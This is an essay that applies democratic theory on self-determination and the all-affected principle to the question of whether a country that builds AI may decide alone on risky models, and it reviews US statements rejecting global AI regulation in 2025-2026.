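# National self-determination as a defense against outsiders' claims over AI development

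## What the claim is and what it answers

National self-determination is the principle that a people may choose its own political status and run its own economic, social and cultural life. In disputes over artificial intelligence, governments use it to reject outsiders' claims, arguing that a nation alone may decide how it builds and uses AI. Political theorists have worked out the reasoning behind such arguments in some detail, mostly without AI in mind.

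Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the claim plainly in New Delhi, where he headed the American delegation (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He said that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, and he warned other countries against international efforts that were either "purely symbolic" or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". That November, President Trump likewise told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

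Much of the New Delhi speech concerned using AI. Kratsios urged countries to adopt American chips and models quickly, run them on infrastructure inside their own borders and adapt them to local languages. Few people would dispute that Kenya decides whether Kenyan hospitals use a chatbot. The claim is harder to judge when it comes from a developer state, a country where frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the time) is built. Kratsios said the leading American platforms had a billion users, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. An American company's decisions about its model affect all of those people, and possibly others who have never used it.

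### The all-affected principle

The defense answers the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. The usual modern source is *After the Revolution?* (1970), in which the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that anyone whom a government's decisions affect should be entitled to take part in governing. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that Dahl thought this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but began listing its awkward consequences almost immediately. One city might need different electorates for schools and for zoning. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because American politics affected his country so much,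 and Dahl wondered whether he had a point. The self-determination defense has to meet the same complaint from outsiders affected by a decision to train or release an AI model.

The principle has a Roman ancestor, *quod omnes tangit*, or "what touches all, all must approve." The phrase comes from the emperor Justinian's *Codex*, which Fordham University's *Internet Medieval Sourcebook* dates to 529. Fung and Gray wrongly place it in the fifth century. The phrase originally concerned guardianship, not voting. When several guardians looked after one ward, a court had to summon all of them before it could end the joint guardianship, according to Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015). For ordinary business, one guardian's approval was enough, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann writes in *Quod Omnes Tangit*, because people trading with the ward had to be able to rely on it.

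Medieval lawyers then greatly extended the rule. Gaines Post (1946), in *A Romano-Canonical Maxim, ‘quod omnes tangit,’ in Bracton*, connects it with the royal writs that told communities to send representatives to Parliament. From the late thirteenth century, the kings of England and France needed the consent of nobles, prelates and communities of lesser free men when they sought extraordinary taxes or backing against Pope Boniface VIII.

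A defender of national decisions can appeal to the maxim's Roman origin. It applied to guardians who held one office together, and it gave no say to the ward's neighbors and creditors, however much they may have cared about the outcome. Americans and Kenyans, the defender could say, hold no joint office over American AI. The political theorist Laura Valentini makes a similar modern argument, which Fung and Gray summarize. The Brexit referendum affected her greatly, but as a noncitizen she could not vote in it. She concludes that Britain owed her some influence because she was contributing to the cooperative arrangements that keep the country going, and that the effect on her life would not have been enough by itself. On Liberty Fund's account, however, the medieval jurists saw a general idea of due process in the guardianship rule and thought it fair to apply it to situations Rome had never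 faced, so the history does not settle the matter.

Dahl was writing during the Cold War, when American nuclear policy already affected everybody, and AI makes the problem pressing again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also found that state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations and that safety tests before release were becoming harder to trust. A pathogen or a cyberattack can reach people far from the developer. The benefits are less evenly spread, since more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 percent does across much of Africa,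 Asia and Latin America. People in countries with little access to AI could therefore share the danger and get very little in return.

Private actors, rather than governments, often make these decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that past a certain stage of a corporate project, a private actor is making decisions that could affect all of humanity, and that the changes may be profound enough to require democratic consent. This raises the question of whose consent is required. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites Dahl for the idea that people should have input into decisions that affect them, then assigns the right to deliberate about AI to "citizens". The defense has to justify this step from affected people to citizens, because it could give American citizens a full say over American AI and everyone abroad none.

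One way to justify this defense is to replace the all-affected principle with the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people who live under the coercive law that a decision produces. Most foreigners do not live under American law, so most have no claim. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, thinks this makes the principle tidier but less relevant, since even powerful states no longer control everything that shapes their citizens' lives, and a fully democratic decision in one country can feel like tyranny in the next. He instead narrows the all-affected principle so that only effects on the essential interests of self-development and self-determination count, and the claim to a say grows with the size of the effect. Both sides therefore appeal to self-determination, but they disagree about whose should count.

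### Peoples, states and governments

Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. In one speech, Kratsios moved freely between nations, peoples, countries and "AI sovereignty". Ordinary speech allows that, but the law is stricter. A people is the group that holds the right to self-determination. A state is a legal entity with a territory, a population and a government that can deal with other states. Sovereignty is the state's legal authority over its territory and its independence from other states. The terms are easily confused because a sovereign state usually acts for a people, though it need not.

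The Navajo Nation is a people without a state of its own. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, the political theorist Anna Stilz uses it as her example of a group inside a larger country that has its own decisions to make, such as whether its elementary schools teach in Navajo or only in English. If the US government set one AI policy for the whole country, it would be exercising American sovereignty, but the policy would not necessarily be an exercise of Navajo self-determination.

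South Africa under apartheid is an example of a sovereign state whose government did not speak for its people. It had a seat at the United Nations but denied most of its population the vote. In 1974 the General Assembly barred the South African delegation from its session, although the country remained a member.

The right to self-determination has its legal basis in the UN Charter and the two human rights covenants of 1966. Article 1(2) of the Charter lists, as one of the UN's purposes, developing friendly relations among nations on the basis of equal rights and the self-determination of peoples. The covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, open with an identical Article 1, under which all peoples, by virtue of their right of self-determination, "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and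 cultural development". Neither the Charter nor the covenants define a people.

AI policy can naturally be read as part of economic development, so Article 1 gives the defense real support. But the foreign peoples a government wants to keep out also have a right to self-determination, and the same article obliges states to respect it. The article also lets a people dispose freely of its natural wealth, but this does not remove obligations under international law.

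### What an outsider may claim

"Having a say" can refer to several different demands, and the differences between them matter. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia. The Bolivians might ask Peru to weigh their interests when it decides what to do about the factories. They might ask Peru not to seriously harm them. Or they might ask to share in the decision, by a vote or some other direct influence over the outcome.

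Peru could grant any one of these without the others. Its officials could carefully study the effect on Bolivia and let the factories run anyway, which would satisfy only a demand that Bolivians' interests be weighed. A joint vote would give the Bolivians a say, but the example has about 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians, so if the Peruvians care mostly about their jobs, the pollution will continue. An international commission might do better, because it could hear the Bolivians' case and cap the emissions without letting anyone in either country vote.

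Stilz accepts that a self-governing people must consider outsiders' interests and must not impose significant harm on them. She rejects outsiders' demand for a share in the decision because, she argues, a people governs itself when its institutions follow its members' own shared commitments. If she is right, self-determination defeats the demand for a say, but not the demands for consideration and for protection from significant harm. International law already recognizes the demand for protection in the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm abroad.

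The distinctions between the demands are somewhat unclear. Fung and Gray count speaking at a public council as influence. They also count a rule that makes officials review the effects of their decisions, though they call it weaker than a vote. Stilz does not count such a rule, because a kind monarch could also review how decisions affect subjects who have no power. Her usage is more helpful here, since hardly any defenders of national choice object to officials considering foreigners.

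It also shows how much Kratsios was rejecting at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which argues for international cooperation, proposes comparable criteria for evaluating AI systems, verification of commitments and joint response to incidents. These measures could constrain a developer state, and a government may have good reasons to dislike them. But they are much weaker than giving foreigners a vote on what an American company trains, so an argument against such a vote is not enough on its own to reject them.

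### Self-regarding choices and imposed risks

Much of the defense's appeal comes from an older idea about individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". By self-regarding conduct he meant conduct that affects the person himself "directly, and in the first instance", and he accepted that it could also affect others. Once conduct caused definite damage to others, or even "a definite risk of damage", he held that liberty no longer protected it.

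Mill extended the idea to whole communities. Some English writers wanted to suppress Mormon polygamy in Utah. Mill disliked polygamy, but he denied that one community had a right to force another to be civilized, and he objected to interference by people thousands of miles away who had "no part or concern in it".

A nation's choice is self-regarding if its important effects fall on that nation. French rules on chatbots in French schools are close to self-regarding. An imposed risk is a chance of serious harm that one party's choice creates for others who have not accepted it. If a new model might help a stranger make a pathogen, it concerns people thousands of miles away, and Mill's defense of Utah does not cover the company or the state that hosts it.

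Mill did not specify how definite the risk has to be, and for AI the evidence is thin where it matters most. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A developer state can exploit this uncertainty to dismiss every unproven danger, and its critics can use it to treat every conceivable danger as a trespass.

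The comparison with a single person is also weak because Mill's drunkard ruins his own health, whereas a nation's gamble can harm people who did not choose it. Its government takes the gamble, or leaves a company free to take it, and some of those who lose at home may have opposed it or never heard of it.

Fung and Gray open their discussion with a case that closely resembles the dispute over AI, taken from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions milder weather and others worse storms. Texas is too libertarian to object, and the federal government barely notices. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping". Fung and Gray then ask a harder question, which is whether those harmed abroad would have any say if the United States were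 well governed and stood to gain, and its people fully supported the scheme. For AI, the answer depends on four questions.

- Who chooses? The defense protects the choices of a people. A company's decision, or a government's decision that its public never had a chance to influence, needs some further argument before it counts as one.
- What crosses the border? The more of the danger that stays at home, the closer the choice comes to Mill's self-regarding conduct.
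- What does the choosing nation owe to the people it exposes? It might owe them a hearing, due care, compensation or a share in the decision, and these differ a great deal in cost.
- What may outsiders do if they do not get what they are owed? They can protest, sue, regulate whatever enters their own markets or, at the far end, send the soldiers.

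## The liberal nationalist argument that a people may decide alone

Liberal nationalism is the view that national self-rule has moral value, within limits set by individual rights and duties to outsiders. Its defenders have to explain why one nation may make a decision alone when it affects people in other nations. Stilz argues in detail that a people may often do so, which is the conclusion nationalists want, but she disagrees with them about what makes a people. She thinks a people forms when its members cooperate politically and come to value doing so, and she doubts that a shared language or culture marks out a people in advance.

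### From four suitors to the Navajo Nation

She begins with an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose marriage to one woman. Her answer will matter a great deal to all four, and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, yet nobody suggests that the five should vote on it. Nozick concluded that people sometimes have a right to affect others' lives, even in important ways.

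Supporters of the all-affected principle have tried to narrow it so that the suitors get no say. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, by Warren, counts only effects on self-determination and self-development. Stilz replies that this does not exclude the suitors, because marrying the person one loves is surely part of self-development. Warren's proportional rule would give the woman the most votes and each suitor a few, but Stilz doubts that the suitors should have any. The woman ought to consider their feelings and refuse them kindly, but the decision is hers.

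Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, agrees that the suitors get no vote but thinks the example hides how little freedom the woman has. When Nozick was writing, in the early 1970s, American law did not let her marry another woman, and staying single carried legal and social penalties, so other people had already fixed her options. A country with no AI industry may similarly be free to choose among foreign models but have no influence over what those models are.

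Stilz extends the point from individuals to associations. In 2016 Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, more people than it had students and faculty. If they could vote on admissions, they would presumably admit themselves, and the university could no longer do its work. Justice limits what Harvard may decide, so it may not reject applicants for their race, religion or sex, but within those limits it need not give them a say. Parents likewise need not consult pensioners about whether a child takes piano lessons or learns programming, although the child's future taxes will help pay their pensions.

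Finally, Stilz extends the argument to a people. The Navajo Nation's choice of school language may reduce textbook salesmen's profits and put English teachers out of work, but she thinks the decision is still the Navajo Nation's alone. If a university can have a right to make decisions that affect outsiders, she sees no reason why a political community cannot.

If she is right, being affected by a decision does not settle who should make it. One first has to know which decisions fall within whose rights, and that takes a separate theory of individual and collective autonomy and of what justice requires. Some defenders of the all-affected principle reply that it only ever applied to matters properly open to democratic decision. Stilz calls this ad hoc, because one must then sort the decisions before applying the principle. Valentini reaches a similar conclusion about academic hiring. A university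 might let a whole department choose a new professor, or a small committee, or a committee with outside experts. Which is best depends on what the university is for and how well the department gets along, so asking who is affected does not settle the choice.

The examples are limited because the suitors, applicants and salesmen all lose something they had no right to, and none of them is in danger. If the woman celebrated her engagement by firing a rifle over the suitors' heads, her right to choose a husband would not cover the shooting. Stilz would agree, because she holds that justice limits every autonomy right she describes. The examples therefore don't settle whether a national AI project is more like choosing a husband or firing over the suitors' heads.

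### Weighing interests without sharing power

Stilz distinguishes considering outsiders' interests, which she calls substantive justification, from giving outsiders a say, which she calls procedural justification. Substantive justification requires decision-makers to aim for a fair balance among everyone whose interests are at stake as a matter of justice. Procedural justification requires giving those people influence through an institution, for example by a vote. She says nearly every moral theory requires substantive justification, so the all-affected principle adds something new only if it requires procedural justification.

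One practical reason for giving affected outsiders a vote is that they can use it to protect themselves, which ought to make decisions fairer. Stilz's example of the Peruvian factories shows how this can fail. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians vote together on an emissions cap, it needs just over 20 million votes to pass. Even if every Bolivian supports the cap, just over 10 million Peruvians, about a third of the country, must also support it, and in her scenario nearly all Peruvians back the factories. The Bolivians therefore lose, and Peru can also defend the result by pointing out that they had a vote.

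Giving the Bolivians heavier votes would not obviously help. If each of their votes counted for more than three Peruvian votes, they could win whenever they all agreed, and could shut the factories regardless of the effect on Peruvian workers. To weight the votes fairly, someone would first have to work out how much each side's interests should count, which is the question the vote was meant to answer.

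Stilz acknowledges that her preference for an international commission, whose rulings people could contest, depends on circumstances. Voters who understood and cared about each other's lives might reach a fair balance on their own, and a cleverer voting system might work better than simple majority rule. But she doubts that most voters know or care enough about people far away. She points out that someone in the Netherlands will struggle to understand the interests of people in the Central African Republic.

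A government can cite Stilz against giving foreigners a vote, but she proposes a regulatory commission instead. The Peruvians would win a joint vote but could lose before the commission, which would take the decision away from both them and the Bolivians. A country that wants to be left alone may therefore fare worse under the commission than under a joint vote.

### Shared political will

A vote might also matter for its own sake. If a person ought to direct their own life, and other people's political decisions shape that life, then perhaps the person needs a share in those decisions to be free.

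Stilz accepts the worry but rejects global democracy as the solution, because each voter would share power with some seven billion others and have practically no control over anything. She compares this to a large group of friends at dinner. A diner decides for herself when she orders her own meal, but not when the group chooses it by majority vote, even though she has a vote too.

This objection also applies to national elections, since one vote among tens of millions controls very little. Stilz therefore bases self-rule on a shared political will rather than on voting. On her account, people govern themselves when they jointly intend to keep up a political enterprise and agree on the general terms for running it, even if they disagree about particular decisions. She gives the example of her own academic department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she still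 wants the department to decide by its usual procedure, and she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled it, even in favor of her preferred candidate.

Her clearest example of voting without self-rule is an imagined annexation of Germany. The Allies occupied Germany in 1945 after a just use of force. Suppose the United States had then made its zone an American state and held a referendum to approve this, giving an equal vote to every American and to every German in the zone. Americans, who greatly outnumbered the Germans, would have cast nearly all the votes in favor. The annexation would still have been illegitimate, because the Germans had never shared in the enterprise that came to rule them.

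Stilz also thinks self-rule is possible without elections. A people could freely agree to leave daily government to a monarch, if it had some way to change its mind later, such as a procedure for amending the constitution. She still thinks many societies owe their members equal votes, as a recognition that citizens are equals. So her argument can protect an unelected government, but only if it respects basic rights and lets people think, speak and organize freely. A government that jails its critics cannot show that its institutions express a shared will, because nobody can find out what that will is.

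The account has weaknesses. No large country is unanimous, and Stilz allows a state to coerce dissenters when their values are gravely unjust or when no workable arrangement could accommodate them. Groups that remain alienated and could govern themselves without unreasonable burdens may have a claim to their own institutions. These conditions seem sensible but leave a lot to judgment. Stilz also sets aside another argument for votes across borders, that excluding people treats them as inferiors, and says her chapter is not a complete case against global democracy.

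### A standing electorate and a single dangerous decision

Other writers defend national electorates on the basis of what democracy needs to work. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that it needs political equality, which includes a real opportunity to influence decisions as well as the formal right to vote. Song adds that equality depends on solidarity, because citizens have to listen to each other, sometimes give way in the expectation that others will do the same later, and pay for schemes that help poorer people take part.

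She thinks the all-affected principle would damage these conditions in two ways. First, an electorate that included everyone would dilute each person's influence and greatly weaken solidarity. Second, electorates would be unstable. A trade treaty and a dam affect different people, so each would need its own electorate, and voters would spend much of their time arguing about who should vote. Representatives would not know in advance whom they had to answer to. A territorial state avoids these problems. It enforces equal rights, and its citizens have had time to build some trust in each other and in its institutions.

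The British political theorist David Miller has long argued that a shared national culture supplies the necessary trust. His article *Democracy's Domain* (2009), as Song reports it, also holds that the social bonds democracy relies on develop more easily in relatively small electorates. Song shares this concern about size but does not think solidarity has to be national. Miller would still give outsiders some voice. He suggests that people whom a foreign government is likely to coerce could send representatives to address its legislature before it decides.

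These are good reasons for Americans to have a Congress and Kenyans a parliament, and for neither country to redraw its electorate for every bill. They are much less clearly reasons to exclude outsiders from a single hazardous decision. If a permanent international council ruled only on whether a proposed AI release creates a serious danger of a pandemic, its membership would not change from case to case, so the problem of instability would mostly disappear. Its members would know whom they represented, and national legislatures would still decide everything else.

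Solidarity does not help the defender much here either. Paying for a stranger's medical care year after year takes more fellow feeling than refraining from exposing the stranger to a new disease. And if Americans feel little concern for Kenyans, Kenyans have a greater need for protection that does not depend on American goodwill.

Writing about immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a reason for having a border is not automatically a reason for one side to control it alone. This distinction also applies well here. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have a border, and they decide jointly through Canada's federal institutions who may cross it. One common argument for small political units is that they give people more control over their lives. Abizadeh points out that this argument fails when a problem is too large for the small unit to manage, and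 the same reasoning then favors a larger one. A pathogen that could spread to every country looks like such a problem.

Song's objections do count against an actual vote, because an electorate of billions would have little information about a technical danger and few ties among its members. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates a decision's domain (where and to whom it applies), its constituency (who makes it) and its scope (which issues are on the agenda), and argues that they have to be settled together. When an American decision endangers Kenyans, one response is to add Kenyans to the constituency. Another is to reduce the scope, so that Congress keeps its voters but loses the authority to approve certain dangers. Song leaves some room for compromise, since she accepts that the all-affected principle might supplement territorial boundaries.

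### Who draws the limits?

The Australia-based political theorist Robert Goodin accepts the consequence that Song wants to avoid. His 2007 argument, which Song sets out, starts from a circular problem. Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. If a legislature votes on whether to release a dangerous model, foreigners are at risk only if it approves the release, so nobody can list the people at risk until after the vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. In principle, this would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

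*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* judges that the only coherent reading of the principle includes everybody, but adds that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Goodin acknowledges that a worldwide electorate is impractical, and in practice he and Abizadeh both recommend subjecting states' decisions to international law.

Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, gives a less sweeping version. He argues that neighbors used to make political decisions together because their dealings were frequent, deep, wide-ranging and fairly certain to happen. Those features mattered morally, and distance was only a rough guide to them. Now that people have such dealings across the world, distant people may deserve votes, perhaps only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. This argument naturally supports giving foreigners some say over how American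 AI platforms operate, since the platforms have users all over the world. It fits catastrophes less well, because their effects are deep but neither frequent nor certain, although Goodin notes that a rare encounter, such as one with an oncologist, can matter more than daily contact with a neighbor.

Goodin also agrees that some matters should not go to a vote. He separates the question of who should vote from the question of what government may decide, and his principles of limited government and decentralization would keep many decisions private or local. He and Stilz could therefore both let the woman choose her husband and the Navajo Nation choose its school language. They disagree about whether a state's independence deserves the same protection as a person's, or is a convenient arrangement that globalization has made partly outdated.

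Abizadeh's challenge is more fundamental, because it concerns the authority to draw these limits. A people that claims a right to decide alone assumes that it is the proper group to decide. It cannot settle this by voting, because it would first have to choose the voters. Borders add to the problem, he argues, because drawing one exercises power over the people outside it while denying them a say. He concludes that democracy has no natural boundary. Separate peoples may still govern themselves, but their right to do so derives from the self-determination of a "global demos", the whole of humanity acting as one democratic public. Americans may control American borders alone only if institutions that include foreigners have first agreed to it.

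Abizadeh's argument does not automatically extend to AI, because it rests on coercion, such as a guard who turns a migrant back or a law that threatens her with prison. An American decision to allow a model's release does not coerce Kenyans, even if it puts them in danger. Extending his conclusion to dangerous technology requires adding the all-affected principle, which he says he does not reject but does not need.

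Stilz answers that no procedure has unlimited authority, not even a global one. If a democracy abolished freedom of conscience or assigned everyone an occupation, its citizens would have no reason to regard its decisions as binding. She thinks collective rights limit authority in the same way, so peoples do not simply get their rights from the global majority. If the US government, or some future world democracy, merged the Navajo Nation into a larger unit against its members' will, they would have no reason to accept the decision, however many people had voted for it.

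That argument is convincing in the extreme case, since abolishing a people's self-government is the collective equivalent of abolishing freedom of conscience. Stopping a people from releasing one AI model is not equivalent, because they keep their legislature, courts, schools and language. Stilz shows that there is a core of self-government no majority may take away, but she does not show that the people itself should decide where that core ends. If it did, every state could declare the dangers it creates a domestic matter.

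Rodin (2025) gives the defender another reply in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* He thinks Abizadeh leaves legitimacy permanently unsettled, and argues that a state only has to satisfy its own citizens. This may well explain why Americans should obey American law, but it does little to settle what Americans may do to Kenyans, who never had a duty to obey that law.

### What this means for a country that builds AI

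Stilz does not write about AI, but her argument has fairly definite consequences for it if we assume, for now, that a company's decisions can count as a people's. By her argument, a country may decide whether its judges use chatbots, what its schools permit, how much public money goes to data centers and which languages a publicly funded model must support. It may do so even when foreigners end up worse off. If American companies replaced call centers in Manila with AI, the Filipino workers would be in much the same position as the English teachers in the Navajo case.

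Stilz writes that a people's right to decide alone does not cover decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights", and that somebody must regulate such decisions. It is not entirely clear what counts as significant harm. Losing a job is a large loss for a worker in Manila, so the phrase must mean something narrower than a large loss. Elsewhere in the chapter she says a people may affect outsiders as long as it violates no duty of justice toward them. On that reading, a people may take outsiders' customers but may not expose them to a pathogen, and the cases in between depend on a theory of global justice that the chapter does not supply.

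For dangerous decisions, she prefers international courts or oversight bodies to giving foreigners a vote, and suggests that these bodies might need proportionate representation from non-Western countries. A joint vote on AI is unattractive for a different reason than in Peru, where the Bolivians were a minority whom the Peruvians could outvote. People outside the United States outnumber Americans by more than 20 to one, so Americans would risk losing a worldwide vote on American AI, much as Harvard's faculty would if the rejected applicants could vote. The outsiders would not vote as a bloc either. Some countries would want cheap access to the best models and others tighter safeguards, so the people in most danger might still lose.

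Stilz holds that a self-governing people may be forced to submit to global institutions only to secure basic justice for others. An oversight body limited to that purpose could not tell Kenya how to use AI in its hospitals or tell the United States how to tax its AI companies, but it could examine a release that endangered people abroad, and perhaps stop it. Stilz adds that peoples can have a duty to create such institutions where justice depends on their cooperation, as with climate change. A developer state therefore could not escape the limit just by refusing to create the body that enforces it.

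### Small chances of very large harm

Stilz's examples of cross-border harm, such as pollution and climate change, are already happening. The worst harms from AI may never happen, and she does not discuss whether a small chance of catastrophe counts as significant harm. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model creates a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million of the world's eight billion people.

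The limit would be useless for the dangers where it matters most if it applied only once harm had occurred. A government that took a 1 in 10,000 risk of a pandemic might say that it harms nobody unless the pandemic occurs, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it would turn out to be right. Peru can cut next year's emissions after losing a case, but a court that ruled after a pandemic could not help the people who had died. Stilz's wording also suggests a broader limit, since a decision can threaten people's rights without ending up violating them.

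If the risk itself counts as harm, its size looks very different for one person than for the whole world. A randomly chosen person has a one in 800,000 chance of dying in this pandemic, far less than most people's risk from a year of traffic. Countries constantly impose risks of that size on each other, for instance by flying airliners over their neighbors. If each one violated somebody's rights, no country could decide much by itself. Across the whole world, however, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If Peru's factories were certain to kill 10,000 Bolivians, anyone would call that significant harm.

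Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether tiny risks to many people add up in this way, and Stilz's argument does not depend on either answer. Her own values give some reason to take the larger number seriously. Ten thousand road deaths scattered around the world would leave every country's institutions intact, but a pandemic that killed 100 million people could wreck a small country's government and end, at least for a time, its people's ability to run their own affairs. Anyone who values collective self-government should count that as a loss on top of the deaths. Iris Young, who sees self-determination as a relation among peoples that depend on each other, would probably take this argument further.

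The comparison with airliners is also weaker than it looks. Peru and Bolivia fly planes over each other's territory, and people in both countries get to travel. People with little access to frontier AI get no such exchange.

But nobody knows the probability. If the experts' estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, the expected deaths would range from 100,000 down to 10. If every imaginable catastrophe counted, we would be back to Goodin's electorate of everyone who might possibly be affected, now with a veto, and a people would have little left to decide.

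The most defensible position is probably that a small chance of harm counts when there is specific evidence for it, the harm would be vast and irreversible, and the people exposed have no practical way to avoid it. If a company's own tests fail to rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons, that is evidence of this kind, though it does not show that the danger is large. The company and its government will usually hold most of the relevant evidence, so they cannot reasonably ask outsiders to trust that a risk is negligible while refusing to let anyone they do not control examine the tests.

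## The American refusal of global AI rules at the United Nations, 2025–2026

Between February 2025 and November 2026, American officials repeatedly criticized global rules for AI before international audiences. Their reasons varied from speech to speech, and only some concerned self-determination.

### From Paris to Shenzhen

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, according to NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*. He objected that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said America "cannot and will not accept that" and that it would be a terrible mistake for those countries too, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit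 in Paris*. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, but China signed it, which Fortune (2025) called a surprise.

By autumn the argument was about sovereignty. On September 24, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), he placed his hopes in citizens, statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He also warned that overregulation made it more likely that someone would use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

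Other speakers that day used sovereignty to argue for international rules. Algeria's foreign minister thought the UN convention on cybercrime could protect states' sovereignty over their data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because "a few countries and private companies" held so much power over everyone else. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned governments against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies. Russia was closer to the American position, since it doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many seats.

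The United States was still open to some cooperation. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. American diplomats then spoke of working with "like-minded nations".

In New Delhi the following February, Kratsios made his remark about "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also accused regulators of trading a country's capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". This complaint is about the meeting's mood and does not suggest that the meeting had taken power from anyone.

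Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed a new term, "innovation sovereignty", on June 25, 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on technology supply chains. He contrasted it with the "digital sovereignty" that he said some governments believed in, by which he meant building and controlling every layer of the technology at home. He measured innovation sovereignty by a country's "ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This measure leaves out who decides, which is the concern of self-determination. A country could contribute to many breakthroughs while a foreign government or company made all the important decisions about them.

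AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly that September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 22 Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, said the United States was leading China "by a lot", and promised he was "not going to stifle growth", Arab News reported. In the same speech he rejected global taxes and global government and argued that nations had a right to remain sovereign, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

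Kratsios made the argument most clearly the next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he advised the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." Anews reported that he wanted to keep international dialogue from drifting "towards global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists the measures he cited as proof that Washington was already acting, including work with AI companies on testing new models. At the same meeting, Bengio described a threat "that none can contain alone".

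In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump went further, opposing both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. He added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Taken literally, this would cover a law that a foreign parliament passed for its own people, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice two months earlier. Trump may have been speaking loosely, since he also said the technology had "bad elements" that needed careful management. The United States was still willing to make international commitments with countries of its choosing, having signed a declaration with nine partners four days earlier on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure.

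### Which of these arguments concern self-determination

The speeches contain at least four different arguments. One way to sort them is to ask whether each would still apply if Congress passed the same rule that an international body had proposed. An objection based on self-determination should no longer apply, because Americans would have made the rule for themselves. Any objection that still applies is to the rule itself, regardless of who makes the rule.

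The argument from accountability passes this test. American voters can vote out members of Congress but not UN officials, so it matters which of them writes the law. The argument is strongest when legislators actually pass laws. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force, a group Trump named in October 2026 to lead his AI policy, has no statutory authority. But a weak national law would not by itself give an international body the right to step in.

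The argument from local knowledge only partly supports national self-determination over AI. Health officials in Nairobi know more about Kenyan hospitals than a committee in Geneva does, and Kenyans may want different things from AI than Americans do. But much of this argument depends on distance, so it could just as well favor Alaska over the federal government. It also applies only where local conditions differ. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so in Nairobi as well as in Texas, and the people who know most about the model are probably the engineers at the company that built it.

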